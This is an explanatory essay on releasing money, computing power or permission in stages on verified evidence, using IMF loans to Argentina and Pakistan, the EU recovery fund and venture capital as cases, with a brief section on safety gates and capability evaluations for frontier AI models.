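# Releasing funding or computing power in stages, on evidence and under supervision

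## The parts of a staged release scheme

Staged release means handing over money, computing power or permission in instalments, each of which depends on evidence about the one before. Funders and regulators use it when they can't tell in advance whether a recipient will deliver, or whether what it is building will be safe. The International Monetary Fund lends this way, California allows driverless cars onto its roads this way, and several AI developers now apply similar rules to their own models.

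The WASH Results Programme, which paid international charities for work on water, sanitation and hygiene, is a plain example. Itad (2020), a consultancy, describes its terms. The programme made every payment, including the first, only after an independent team had verified a result named in the contract. Most of these results were numbers of people reached. The evidence came largely from the charities' own monitoring data, which the verifiers checked and supplemented with some data of their own.

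Each of those payments was a tranche, an instalment of money, computing power or permission that is released separately. A tranche's trigger is the finding that determines, under rules set beforehand, whether it is released or withheld. A trigger may rest on a milestone, which is a step the recipient either has or hasn't taken, such as passing a law or flying a test flight, or on a target, which is an agreed quantity, such as a number of vaccinated children. The verifier checks whether the recipient has met the trigger. The WASH programme used outsiders as verifiers, but a funder can do the checking itself, and some schemes leave it to the recipient.

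A supervisor usually monitors the recipient between tranches. Unlike a verifier, who checks a particular claim on a particular date, a supervisor can step in at any time, though one body often does both jobs. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and pay for them in rounds, supervise closely. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe contracts that let investors replace an underperforming chief executive or push the company to change direction, and report that investors seem to use these rights often.

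A staged release scheme also sets out what happens when the recipient misses a condition. The funder can hold the tranche until the recipient meets the condition, release part of it, cancel it, or end the whole arrangement. It can also grant a waiver and release the tranche anyway. Some funders can recover what they have already released, mainly to guard against reversals, where the recipient undoes a condition after receiving the tranche, for instance by repealing a law it passed to qualify for the money. How useful this power is depends on what was released. A government may still have the money, but used computing time can't be returned, and a regulator who revokes a permit can stop only future journeys.

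Development banks write much of this into a verification protocol. Mirza's *Group Exercise*, a set of training slides on results-based lending, lists what a protocol should contain: what counts as achievement, who verifies it and when, whether partial payment is possible and how to calculate it, and which data will measure progress and how often the recipient reports them. If the protocol leaves any of these open, the two sides will have to argue about it after a missed target, when the recipient is already counting on the money.

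### What the trigger measures

A funder can pay for effort, outputs or outcomes. In *Program for Results*, Gelb, Diofasi and Postel (2016) sorted the payment conditions of 35 World Bank loans, worth $8.1 billion in total, on roughly this scale. A borrower meets an effort condition by showing an invoice for approved building materials or by completing an agreed action, such as preparing an environmental guide. An output is a product or service delivered, such as a bridge built or repaired. An outcome is the result people wanted in the first place, such as the share of secondary-school girls who reach an agreed standard on a test.

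Outcomes also leave the recipient free to find its own method. Gelb and colleagues agree that they are preferable in concept, but point out that they are hard to calibrate and price, and that the people running a programme have less control over them. Test scores can fall in a bad year even when a school system does everything right. It can also be hard to tell the categories apart. Desks, for example, are an output for a furniture programme but an input for a school. When a project runs from classrooms through attendance and test scores to jobs and higher household income, someone has to decide which of these results count as outputs and which as outcomes.

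Many of the World Bank loans mix the types, and Gelb and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that institutions need to be built if results are to last. The other is that mixing reduces risk, because if some tranches depend only on agreed actions, part of the loan will go out even when the results aren't achieved. That helps a finance ministry plan its budget, but it weakens the link between money and results.

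Funders also choose how payment varies with performance. They can pay in proportion to the result, or pay the full amount if the result reaches a threshold and nothing if it doesn't. In a Brazilian operation, the borrower earned a single payment for setting up a monitoring system, while payments for monitoring water quality required it to meet a target that rose every year.

### What staging is worth

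The argument for staging starts from how badly people forecast. Kerr and colleagues studied the internal records of a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion, and found a correlation of 0.1 between the scores its partners gave companies at first investment and the companies' eventual returns. About 55% of American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return. An investor who can't reliably pick the winners in advance does well to invest a small amount first and use what they learn to decide whether to invest more. The first investment buys what economists call a real option, which is the right to continue without the obligation to do so.

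In an invented example, a project costs 100 and has a 0.3 probability of success. It is worth 250 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A funder who pays the whole sum at once has an expected net return of 0.3 × 250 − 100 = −25, and should decline.

Now suppose the funder pays 20 first and the remaining 80 only if the project passes a test. Of the good projects, those that would succeed if fully funded, 90% pass. Of the bad ones, 20% pass. The funder therefore pays the second tranche in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of cases, and the project succeeds in 27% of cases. The expected value is 0.27 × 250 − 20 − 0.41 × 80 = +14.7. The project and its full cost are the same as before, but the expected value is higher because the funder keeps its 80 in the 59% of cases where the project fails the test.

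| How the funder pays (invented example) | Chance of paying the full 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100% | −25 |
| 20, then 80 after a pass; 20% of bad projects pass | 41% | +14.7 |
| 20, then 80 after a pass; 60% of bad projects pass | 69% | −7.7 |
| 20, then 80 whatever the result | 100% | −25 |

The test can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a release based on evidence that wrongly shows the condition was met, and a false hold is a refusal when the recipient had met it. With a perfect test, the scheme would be worth 31. False passes reduce that by 11.2, because the funder spends 80 on a bad project in 14% of cases. False holds reduce it by another 5.1, because in 3% of cases the funder gives up a project that would have returned 250 for a further 80 of spending.

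If recipients learn to game the test, and the share of bad projects that pass rises from 20% to 60%, the scheme's value drops to −7.7. The scheme breaks even when about 46% of bad projects pass. By the time of the test, the first 20 has already been spent. A project that passes the gamed test has a 39% chance of success and is worth about 98 on average, so paying another 80 is still the right decision at that point. A funder who judges each payment by itself can therefore make payments that are each justified and still lose money on the scheme as a whole.

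A funder who pays whatever the test shows again loses 25 on average, however good the test is. Waiving only some failures also does damage, because a project that has failed the original test has only a 5% chance of success, and paying it 80 loses about 67 on average. If the funder waives failures at random, the gain disappears once it waives 37% of them. Staging is worth its cost only when the test separates good projects from bad ones and the funder acts on a bad result.

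Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, reach the first half of that conclusion with more extreme numbers. In their example, a start-up needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average. An experiment has a one in ten chance of a good result, which raises the chance of success to 10%; otherwise the chance falls to zero. The experiment is worth running if it costs less than $8.9 million, which is most of the cost of the project, whereas one that did not change the odds would be worth nothing. If the experiment costs $5.5 million, the second stage can cost up to $45 million before the plan loses money on average.

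Investors do seem to behave as the theory predicts. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more frequently where companies had fewer tangible assets and spent more on research, which makes them harder for outsiders to judge. It is harder to establish whether staging causes good results. Kerr and colleagues matched venture-backed companies founded between 1986 and 1997 with others of the same industry, year and starting size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others, but the venture-backed survivors employed 364% as many people as their whole group had at the start, compared with 67% for survivors in the other group. These results are consistent with a process that closes weak companies and gives more money to strong ones,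 but, as Kerr and colleagues acknowledge, they are also consistent with investors picking better companies to begin with.

### How the measure goes bad

The jump from 20% to 60% in the invented example need not involve fraud. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) show that the investor's option to abandon a project gives the entrepreneur a reason to make short-term results look better than they are, which is called window dressing. Their remedy is to give the investor debt that it can convert into shares. Inflated results then make the investor more likely to convert and take a large part of the company, which gives the entrepreneur a reason not to inflate them. This remedy is not available to a regulator or a charity, which has no such stake to convert.

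Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more general account. An agent divides effort t among several tasks, at a private cost C(t). The employer observes only signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ turns effort into measurable results and ε is noise. The wage is αᵀx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α sets the rate paid on each signal. Noise and the agent's dislike of risk affect which rates the employer should offer, but once the rates are set, the agent chooses the t that maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Work that does not affect the signals can only add to C(t). When the cost depends only on total effort, raising the rate on a measured task leads the agent to move effort away from unmeasured ones.

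Their leading example is pay for teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in order to drill whatever the test covers. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

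Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the incentive on the measurable part should be, and that in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage. This is awkward for anyone designing a staged scheme because, applied to funding, it means an unconditional grant can beat a conditional one when the only available trigger measures a small part of what the funder wants. They also show that an employer can restrict what an agent does instead of rewarding results, which is a decent argument for close supervision where the evidence is poor.

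### The will to withhold

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examines the political and institutional pressures that lead venture capitalists to keep unsuccessful investments alive, even though they are experienced, compete with one another and have their own returns at stake. Some firms are better at stopping than others, and *Pulling the Plug* (2018) links this ability to better performance. According to Kerr and colleagues, stopping is even harder inside large corporations, because managers' careers depend on the project, the parent company can always find a little more money, and a mildly disappointing result can be interpreted hopefully. The IMF also faces the politics of dealing with governments.

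One remedy is to bring in a judge who has no earlier decision to defend, as venture firms often do by adding a new investor at each round. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) found that companies whose existing investors funded a round by themselves were more likely to fail and less likely to go public. Insiders may have been too lenient, or outsiders may just have been good at avoiding weak companies, so the finding supports using outside judges but doesn't show that their involvement improves a company's chances.

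Reluctance to stop projects also affects which ones begin. Investors who promise patience attract entrepreneurs, many of whom dislike the prospect of an early shutdown. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that these investors will then choose safer projects, because a risky project is worth starting only if they can abandon it. In the invented example, a funder who knows it will keep paying regardless of the results expects to lose 25, so it should never hand over the first 20.

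### What staging costs

Staging is worthwhile only if its total costs are less than the 14.7 gain. Delay alone could eliminate that gain if waiting for the test cut the value of a successful project by 22%, from 250 to about 196. Reporting also takes staff time on both sides. IRC (2016), in a note on the World Bank's results-based loans, observes that more rigorous verification costs more, so a funder who wants fewer false passes generally has to pay more for verification. Stricter standards can also produce more false holds. In the example, each extra percentage point of false holds reduces the gain by 0.51, nearly as much as the 0.56 for a point of false passes.

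Staging makes it hard for the recipient to plan, because it must hire people and sign leases before it knows whether the next tranche will come. Where a scheme pays only after the work is done, as the WASH programme did, the recipient must also find working capital elsewhere. Even a good test result may not bring the next payment, since a sound company may reach its next round when capital is scarce. Venture investors call this financing risk. Fewer, larger tranches reduce it but leave the investor with less to withhold. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that this trade-off is most severe for the most novel projects, which have the most to gain from staging and are the most exposed to a sudden shortage of money.

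A less visible drawback of staging is that it steers money towards whatever is easy to measure early and away from projects that nobody can test cheaply. Software firms can try an idea on real customers for a small sum, but a new way of producing energy may need a full-size plant before anyone knows whether it works. Kerr and colleagues describe venture investors retreating from biofuel and solar production after learning this from experience. Cheaper tests can make such projects fundable again. Simulating the inside of a reactor on a supercomputer let investors fund early work at the nuclear company TerraPower without first building a test reactor, which can cost up to $4 billion.

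### Success, danger and AI

In the schemes described so far, a good result releases more resources. Other schemes withhold resources when there are signs of danger. In drug trials, for example, doctors raise the dose in steps and stop when serious side effects appear. AI has schemes of both kinds, and its terms need a short introduction.

Compute is the processing done by AI chips. People measure it in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), in chip-hours, or as a share of a company's total capacity. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, and in practice more, since chips rarely run at full speed. The choice of unit affects what a tranche permits. A limit in FLOP caps the total compute used, while a limit set as a share of capacity caps the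 rate of use, and that cap rises whenever the company buys more chips.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A gate is a point in training or deployment that a developer may pass only after a review.

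The same evaluation result can trigger both the release of funding and a pause for safety. Suppose that halfway through training, a model finds and exploits a flaw in software its developers had thought secure. An investor will see this as a reason to pay for the rest of the run, while a safety reviewer will see it as a reason to pause the run until stronger safeguards are in place. The developer is therefore tempted to overstate the model's capabilities to the investor and understate them to the reviewer.

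Possible harm to outsiders also changes the calculation. The invented example counts only the funder's loss of 80 from a false pass. If a bad project, once fully funded, also harmed outsiders, an average harm of 105 per false pass would cancel the whole gain, even with the original, ungamed test. That is barely more than the project's own budget, and the harms that safety reviewers worry about in frontier models are far larger than the cost of training one. Recovering the money would not undo those harms. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that the system is safe before the reviewer approves it. But if the argument rests on evaluations that failed to reveal what the model can do, the result is still a false pass.

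## IMF loans: instalments, reviews and waivers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which is owned by its member governments, has lent in instalments since the 1950s, so it has often had to decide what to do when a borrower misses a condition. A country turns to the IMF when it is running out of the foreign currency it needs for imports and debt payments, usually because private lenders have become too expensive or have stopped lending. The two sides then agree an arrangement, a line of credit that the country can draw on over several years as long as it keeps to an economic programme.

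### From the request to the money

The government negotiates a letter of intent with IMF staff that sets out its policies and targets. A technical annex defines every figure. Staff may also ask for prior actions, steps the government must take before the IMF considers the loan, such as passing a budget or raising electricity prices. The request then goes to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries and cast votes weighted largely by financial contribution. If the Board approves, the country gets its first instalment before the programme has produced any results.

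Later tranches depend on periodic reviews, and some conditions are stricter than others. Quantitative performance criteria are binding targets with a test date, such as a minimum level of central bank reserves on 31 December. Indicative targets are also numerical but aren't binding. Structural benchmarks are milestones, usually laws or administrative reforms. According to the IMF's factsheet on conditionality, if a country misses a performance criterion, the Board must grant a waiver before it can pay, and may do so only if satisfied that the programme will still succeed. A missed benchmark or indicative target needs no waiver, but the Board considers it when judging the programme as a whole.

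Pakistan's current programme has examples of each. *Making stabilisation last* (Geo News, 2026), an article by a research fellow at an Islamabad policy institute, reports that the third review found Pakistan had met all seven binding targets for the end of December 2025 but missed two indicative targets, for overall federal tax revenue and for income tax from retailers. Pakistan had also met a benchmark on gas tariffs, but missed the end-of-March deadline for amending the law on its sovereign wealth fund. Under the Fund's rules, none of these misses required a waiver.

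After a test date, IMF staff visit the country, go through the figures and negotiate the next set of targets. If they are satisfied, they announce a staff-level agreement, which doesn't release any money by itself. They then write a report for the Board, and the country can draw the tranche once the Board completes the review. If staff and government can't agree, the review stays open and the country can't draw the tranche. The Fund does much of its withholding this way, so a programme can be off track for months without anyone declaring that it has failed.

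A condition can concern either results, such as a target for reserves, or actions. The IMF's Guidelines on Conditionality allow both, but normally limit conditions to the Fund's core areas, such as budgets, exchange rates and banking. A 2002 IMF paper examined proposals to rely more on results and to use floating tranches, which a country receives whenever it completes a reform instead of on a fixed date. If a reform is late, a floating tranche avoids the choice between waiving the condition and stopping the whole programme.

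### Who supplies the figures

The borrower supplies most of the figures itself. Its central bank reports the reserves and its finance ministry reports the budget, both following the definitions in the technical annex. IMF staff compare the figures with one another and with what they know of the economy, but they don't audit the government's books.

The Fund's misreporting rules apply if a country draws a tranche because its data show that it met a performance criterion, and better data later show that it didn't. The Fund calls this a noncomplying purchase, whether the error was honest or deliberate. The Board can still grant a waiver, on much the same grounds as before payment. Otherwise the Fund expects the country to repay the tranche early, normally within 30 days. For loans from its general resources, the Fund has four years from the payment to raise the matter.

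These rules let the Fund recover money after a false pass, but they don't cover reversals. A government that truthfully reports enough reserves on 30 June and spends them in July keeps its tranche, although it will probably struggle to pass at the next test date. The EU's recovery fund has separate rules for reversals. The Fund also can't seize the money, but it can refuse to lend again, which matters a good deal to a country with no other lender.

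In 2013 the IMF's Board censured Argentina for publishing inaccurate inflation and growth figures, the first time it had censured any member on those grounds. Argentina had no IMF programme at the time, so the Fund had no instalment to recover.

### Argentina's programme, 2025–2026

In April 2025, Argentina and the Fund agreed on a loan of about $20 billion over four years. The Fund lends in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, whose dollar value moves with the major currencies. Particle.news' *IMF Board Approves $2 Billion Disbursement After First Review* reports a first-review payment of SDR 1.529 billion, about $2 billion, which brought the total disbursed to SDR 10.729 billion. The opening payment must therefore have been SDR 9.2 billion. At the same exchange rate, that is about $12 billion, or 60% of the loan, which Argentina received before the first test date.

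In a press release of 31 July, the IMF (2025) reported that Argentina had missed its first target for net international reserves, set for mid-June. These reserves are roughly the central bank's foreign currency holdings minus its short-term foreign currency debts. Argentina had met the other key criteria and taken corrective measures, and the Board completed the review. This required a waiver because the reserves target was a performance criterion.

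The next miss was much larger. Argentina ended 2025 about $10 billion short of its reserves target, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *IMF pushes for tax reform and faster reserve buildup* (2026), largely because Argentines were moving more of their savings out of pesos and into dollars. The government requested another waiver, according to the IMF's staff report for the second review (2026), and asked the Fund to modify the reserves target for the end of June 2026 to account for the shortfall. The Board completed the review in May 2026 and released about $1 billion, bringing the total to about $15.8 billion, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *IMF approves about US$1-billion disbursement for Argentina in fresh win for Milei* (2026).

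| Board decision | Binding target missed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, April 2025 | None yet tested | About $12 billion |
| First review, July 2025 | Reserves, mid-June 2025 | About $2 billion |
| Second review, May 2026 | Reserves, end of 2025, by $10 billion | About $1 billion |
| Third review, expected mid-December 2026 | Budget, mid-2026 | About $0.9 billion if approved |

The payments add up to a little less than the press total, probably because the dollar value of an SDR changed in the meantime.

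C5N's *El FMI aprobó la tercera revisión del acuerdo con Argentina* quotes the Fund's statement at the third review that reserves had exceeded the end-June target by about $4 billion. The Fund had modified that target after the $10 billion shortfall, so exceeding it doesn't show that Argentina was back on its original path.

This time the problem was the budget. Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, reported that the goal for the 2026 primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments, had come down from 2.2% of output to 1.4%. The government still needed a waiver for missing its mid-year fiscal target, according to Infobae's *El directorio del FMI definirá a mediados de diciembre el desembolso* (2026). Staff announced their agreement in late October, but the Board had not voted by early December.

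So far the Fund has delayed Argentina's money but not refused it. The second-review payment came almost five months after the test date it depended on, and the third will come at least as late. Delay is a mild penalty for missing a binding target by $10 billion, though it does hurt a government that is short of dollars.

### How often the Fund stops paying

Mussa and Savastano, two IMF economists, reported in *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (1999) that countries received less than half of the agreed money in more than a third of the arrangements approved between 1973 and 1997. Some of those countries had recovered and no longer wanted the rest, so the figure overstates how often the Fund refused to pay it.

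Argentina is the best-known case of refusal. In December 2001 the Fund declined to complete a review and held back about $1.3 billion, and within weeks the government stopped paying its bondholders. The Fund's evaluators later criticised it for supporting inadequate policies for too long. The episode can be read as proof that the Fund will withhold money from a large borrower, or as a reason for it to be reluctant to do so again.

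The IMF reviews its loan conditions every few years. In its 2005 review, it found fewer permanent interruptions of programmes than before, but no fall in temporary interruptions or average delays. Waivers for missed structural criteria had not become rarer, and they had become more common in programmes financed from the Fund's general resources. But countries were more likely than before to carry out the waived reforms eventually. Some of the waivers were in effect deadline extensions, and refusing them would have produced false holds, in which funding stops for a country that is only late. A high waiver rate is therefore weak evidence that a lender is lenient unless one also knows whether the borrowers later carried out the reforms.

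The Fund then changed the rules, which makes the later record hard to compare with the earlier one. According to a 2009 IMF paper, many people found performance criteria and waivers needlessly burdensome. The Fund abolished structural performance criteria that year, so a late reform no longer needs a waiver. In a 2018 update, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the Fund's work separately from its management, found a modest improvement in compliance with structural conditions. It also found continuing concern that governments did not regard the programmes as their own.

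The newest review, from 2026, covers 132 arrangements between 2018 and 2024. Geo News reports that countries met more than 80% of structural conditions, on time or late. However, only 27% of reforms planned as a sequence went deeper at each step. A government can meet every benchmark by passing a series of modest laws that leave the underlying problem much as it was. The review also looked at 13 programmes with repeated breaches of binding targets. It judged the responses generally appropriate, though some relied on temporary fixes such as collecting old tax debts.

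In a blog post on the previous review, the IMF (2019) said that three-quarters of programmes had succeeded or partly succeeded. This was the Fund's assessment of its own lending, and "partly succeeded" can cover a wide range of results. The charity Christian Aid points out that the same review found completion rates getting worse.

### Why a lender pays anyway

State firms in socialist economies could overspend because they expected the government to rescue them. The economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint". Dewatripont and Maskin, in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), showed how the same problem can arise with a lender that cares only about its own returns.

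In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, borrowers know whether their projects are good or poor, but the lender doesn't. A good project needs one payment, while a poor one needs a second before it returns anything. Suppose each payment is 10 and a poor project eventually returns 15. No lender would knowingly spend 20 to get back 15. But once the lender has paid the first 10, paying another 10 will bring back 15, so it pays, much like the funder with the gamed test in the earlier invented example. Borrowers with poor projects expect this second payment, so they apply. If the lender could commit to refusing it, they wouldn't apply, and the lender would never have to refuse.

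The proposed remedy is to spread lending among several creditors. If the second 10 has to come from someone else, the first lender must share the proceeds, so it has less reason to monitor the project carefully. The project then returns less, perhaps only 9, so nobody will finance the second stage, and the borrower can foresee this. But this arrangement also stops projects that are slow but worthwhile.

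The IMF is in nearly the opposite position. MercoPress (2026) reported in April that Argentina owed it more than $57 billion, 34.5% of the Fund's outstanding loans. The $900 million tranche awaiting the Board in December is about 1.6% of that debt. According to La Nación's *El directorio del FMI tratará a mediados de mes la tercera revisión* (2026), Argentina must repay the Fund about $332 million on 24 December and pay it roughly $873 million in interest on 1 February, which together exceed the tranche. Hindustan Times' *IMF agreement clears way for release of $900 million for Argentina* puts the amount due to the Fund in 2027 at $7.8 billion. Withholding the tranche would make the Fund less likely to be repaid and could set off the crisis that the programme is supposed to prevent.

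The Argentine government seems relaxed about the outcome. Before the staff-level agreement, C5N quoted the presidential spokesman, Adrián Ravier, as saying that if the country had missed something, it would ask for a waiver and have no problem getting one. The model predicts that borrowers will believe roughly this. A country chooses how hard to try once it has the loan, and expecting a waiver can weaken that effort. It still differs somewhat from an entrepreneur with a poor project, because few governments seek out a currency crisis.

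Still, the waivers don't prove that the Fund gave in. A strict but fair lender might also have continued lending, because Argentina had passed a budget and labour market reforms, and inflation had fallen from triple digits to about 33%. One test is whether the Fund goes easier on borrowers that matter more to its shareholders. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief from Boston University, finds that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to receive loans with less stringent conditions. This is evidence of favouritism in setting conditions, though not directly in waiving them.

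### Making recipients compete

In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Svensson found the same weakness in development aid, where the donor doesn't expect repayment. He traced it to earmarking money for a particular country in advance. The official in charge can't use that country's budget for anything else, so withholding the money hurts people the donor wants to help and frees nothing for anyone else. The donor therefore pays whether or not the government has reformed.

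He proposed that the donor commit a total sum to a group of countries and divide it afterwards according to how well each had done. Suppose a dollar of aid does 80 cents' worth of good in a country that hasn't reformed and $1.20 worth in one that has. If the dollar can only go to the first country or go unspent, the donor will hand it over. If both countries share the same fund, giving the dollar to the first means it can't do more good in the second, so the donor has its own reason to insist on reform.

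Competition also helps donors interpret the evidence. When the price of coffee collapses, every coffee exporter's revenue falls, and a donor looking at one country can't easily tell bad luck from bad policy. Comparing that country with its neighbours removes much of the effect of the shared shock, but only if the countries are similar. It doesn't help with a shock that hits just one of them.

The World Bank does something like this when it divides its funds for poor countries using a formula that includes a policy score. The idea fits the IMF less well. Countries come to the Fund in crises, at different times and for different reasons, and they rarely exhaust its capacity to lend, so refusing one country a loan does little to help another get one. It would also be strange for an emergency lender to favour the countries that were coping best.

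### Shocks, forecasts and domestic choice

The Fund's case for waivers is that a country can miss a target through no fault of its own. War, drought or a jump in oil prices can drain reserves even when the government has done everything it promised, and cutting off the loan then would make things worse. The technical annex covers some of these cases in advance through adjustors, which move a target automatically when, for example, a foreign loan arrives late. Waivers are for cases the annex doesn't cover. The IMF factsheet gives three examples of grounds for a waiver: the deviation was minor, it was temporary, or the government is taking corrective action. A $10 billion miss is hardly minor, so Argentina's second waiver had to rest on something else. The flight into dollars was not entirely an outside shock either, since it depends partly on how far savers trust the government's policies.

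Insisting that a government meet its budget target can also do harm. According to Geo News, the 2026 review found that when revenue falls short, governments often meet their targets by cutting spending, usually on development projects first. Pakistan took 100 billion rupees from its public investment programme to help pay for temporary fuel support after an energy shock. A lender that checked only the budget balance would see that the target had been met, but not that the country had given up roads or power lines to meet it.

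Governments often miss targets because the targets are unrealistic. According to the IMF's post on the earlier review, overoptimistic forecasts had reduced programmes' chances of success, and the newer review found that even fully implemented tax measures often raised less than projected. In a guidance note, the IMF now tells staff to make their forecasts more realistic and to analyse contingency plans more systematically. If staff set targets that a diligent government will often miss, the Board has to forgive misses routinely, and it becomes hard to tell which ones it should have punished. As early as 2002, the IMF acknowledged in a review that people interpreted the guidance on waivers so loosely that it had lost much of its force.

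Other critics object to the conditions themselves. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF’s 2025 Conditionality Review* (2025) argues that the Fund's programmes impose austerity, worsen inequality and leave too little room for consultation. Christian Aid calls a government's supposed ownership of its programme a Hobson's choice, because a country in a debt crisis has no alternative and soon learns which phrases will win approval. A Bengali opinion article in Prothom Alo, *আইএমএফের কর্মসূচিতে যে সংস্কার জরুরি*, objects to secret side agreements. In its example, the public text contains only a revenue target, while a secret agreement obliges the government to raise value added tax if it misses that target.

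The Fund can partly answer this. In its post on the earlier review, it said that programmes had generally protected social spending as a share of output, and that over a third, mostly in low-income countries, had aimed for a looser budget. But social spending still falls if it stays a constant share of a shrinking economy, and a good average doesn't help a country where the cuts were deep. Argentina's cuts to social spending, which the Fund approved, have led to frequent protests. Voters there can replace the government in 2027, but whichever government they elect will still owe the Fund the money.

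If the Fund released instalments for results instead of prescribed actions, borrowing countries would make more of these choices themselves. But governments have less control over results than over their own actions, so the Fund would have to grant more waivers and would find it harder to tell when a borrower deserved one.

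## The EU recovery fund: payment for milestones and targets

The European Union has tried paying governments for both reforms and results, on conditions that each government proposes. In February 2021, a year into the Covid-19 pandemic, it set up the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a temporary fund offering grants and loans to member states. The fund was worth €577 billion at the start of 2026. To get money, a government writes a national plan of reforms and investments, with milestones and targets attached to them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses the plan, and the Council, which represents the national governments, approves it.

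The Commission pays from the recovery fund when a government has met its conditions, whatever the work cost, while other EU programmes usually reimburse a project's costs. EU officials call this approach "financing not linked to costs". If a school costs less than the plan estimated, the payment stays the same, and the country covers any overrun itself.

The exception is pre-financing, an advance a government can receive before meeting any condition. The Commission gets it back by deducting a share from each later payment. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for Member States on operational aspects related to the final phase* (2026), a country must repay whatever is still outstanding on 31 December 2026.

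For years Hungary received only the advance. De Lemos, Loi and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery and Resilience Dialogue with the European Commission*, an analysis for the European Parliament, reported that by the end of January 2026 it had received €919 million of a possible €10.4 billion. The Commission would not pay the rest until Hungary met 27 "super milestones" on judicial independence and the protection of EU money, and Hungary had not yet submitted a payment request. It must have submitted one later that year, because the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026) records final requests from every member state by the end of September.

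### From evidence to payment

A plan groups its conditions into instalments, and a government applies for each instalment when it believes it has met all its conditions. Croatia submitted its eighth request on 15 December 2025. The request included a justification for the milestones and targets, a summary of audits and a management declaration, according to the European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2026). In the declaration, the national authorities must also disclose any earlier milestone they have reversed.

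The Commission then has two months to decide whether the country has met each condition. It works mainly from the government's documents, but it can ask for more and carry out on-site checks. For some milestones and targets, it examines only a sample of the evidence. It took 53 days to find that Croatia had met all six milestones and 11 targets, worth €896.9 million according to Croatia Week's *Croatia secures new €897 million EU payment* (2026).

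The Commission then sends its assessment to the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of officials from the member states, which has four weeks to give an opinion. The Commission must take the opinion into account but remains responsible for the assessment. After a favourable opinion, the Commission adopts a payment decision and transfers the money, minus the share that repays pre-financing.

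Many requests take longer. Finland applied on 2 July 2026, got the Commission's approval on 5 October and received its €229.2 million at the end of November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU disburses €229.2m to Finland as recovery fund deadline loom* (2026). De Lemos and colleagues list 18 requests awaiting assessment at the end of January 2026 and mark 17 of them as late. Judging by the submission dates, only four had waited more than two months, and one of those, from Slovakia, had waited seven.

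If a country has met only some of the conditions for a payment, the Commission pays for those and suspends an amount for each one missed. The government normally has six months to meet the rest. If it fails, the Commission can permanently reduce the grant or loan, after giving the government two months to object.

Bulgaria has fallen short on three payment requests. In October 2025 the Commission found that Bulgaria had missed one milestone in its second request, the reform of its anti-corruption commission, and paid €438.6 million of the €653 million requested. In the third request, Bulgaria missed two of 50 milestones and targets and received €1.47 billion of €1.6 billion. In the fourth, it missed three of 26, as The Brussels Times' *EU holds back funds over Bulgaria’s unfulfilled milestones amid reform demands* (2026) reported in June.

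The Commission can later pay out money it has suspended. It withheld €53.4 million over two energy milestones in Romania's second payment request, then paid €37.05 million after Romania supplied more information and made progress, according to EU Reporter. The second figure is net of pre-financing, so subtracting it from the first doesn't give the amount Romania lost for good.

### The price of a missed milestone

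An annex to the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023) explains how the Commission puts a monetary value on a missed milestone or target. The Commission first divides the value of a country's plan by the number of milestones and targets in it to get a unit value. In its example, a €40 billion plan with 175 milestones and targets has a unit value of about €229 million. A country that also borrows has a second unit value for its loans.

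The Commission then multiplies the unit value by a coefficient that reflects the kind of condition. If the country has met part of an investment target, it counts only the missing share. So, before any further adjustment:

amount withheld = (value of plan ÷ number of conditions) × coefficient × share missed

| Condition missed in the €40 billion plan | Coefficient | Share missed | Amount withheld |
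|---|---|---|---|
| A reform law has not entered into force | 5 | 100% | €1,143 million |
| A milestone of a very large investment with five conditions or fewer | 2 | 100% | €457 million |
| The final milestone of an ordinary investment | 1 | 100% | €229 million |
| A report due before a reform law | 0.5 | 100% | €114 million |
| A target of 10,000 renovated homes, of which 9,000 are finished | 1 | 10% | €23 million |

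Passing a law takes little money but often causes a government a good deal of political trouble, so the coefficient of 5 gives it a reason to go through with it. The penalty for missing an investment milestone is much less closely related to the project's cost. In this plan, investments worth €40 million or less are among the smallest, but missing one milestone for any of them costs the country €114 million, nearly three times the value of a €40 million project. By contrast, if one investment accounted for €4.1 billion of the plan and had five conditions, a country that missed all five completely would lose about €2.3 billion and keep €1.8 billion for work it hadn't done.

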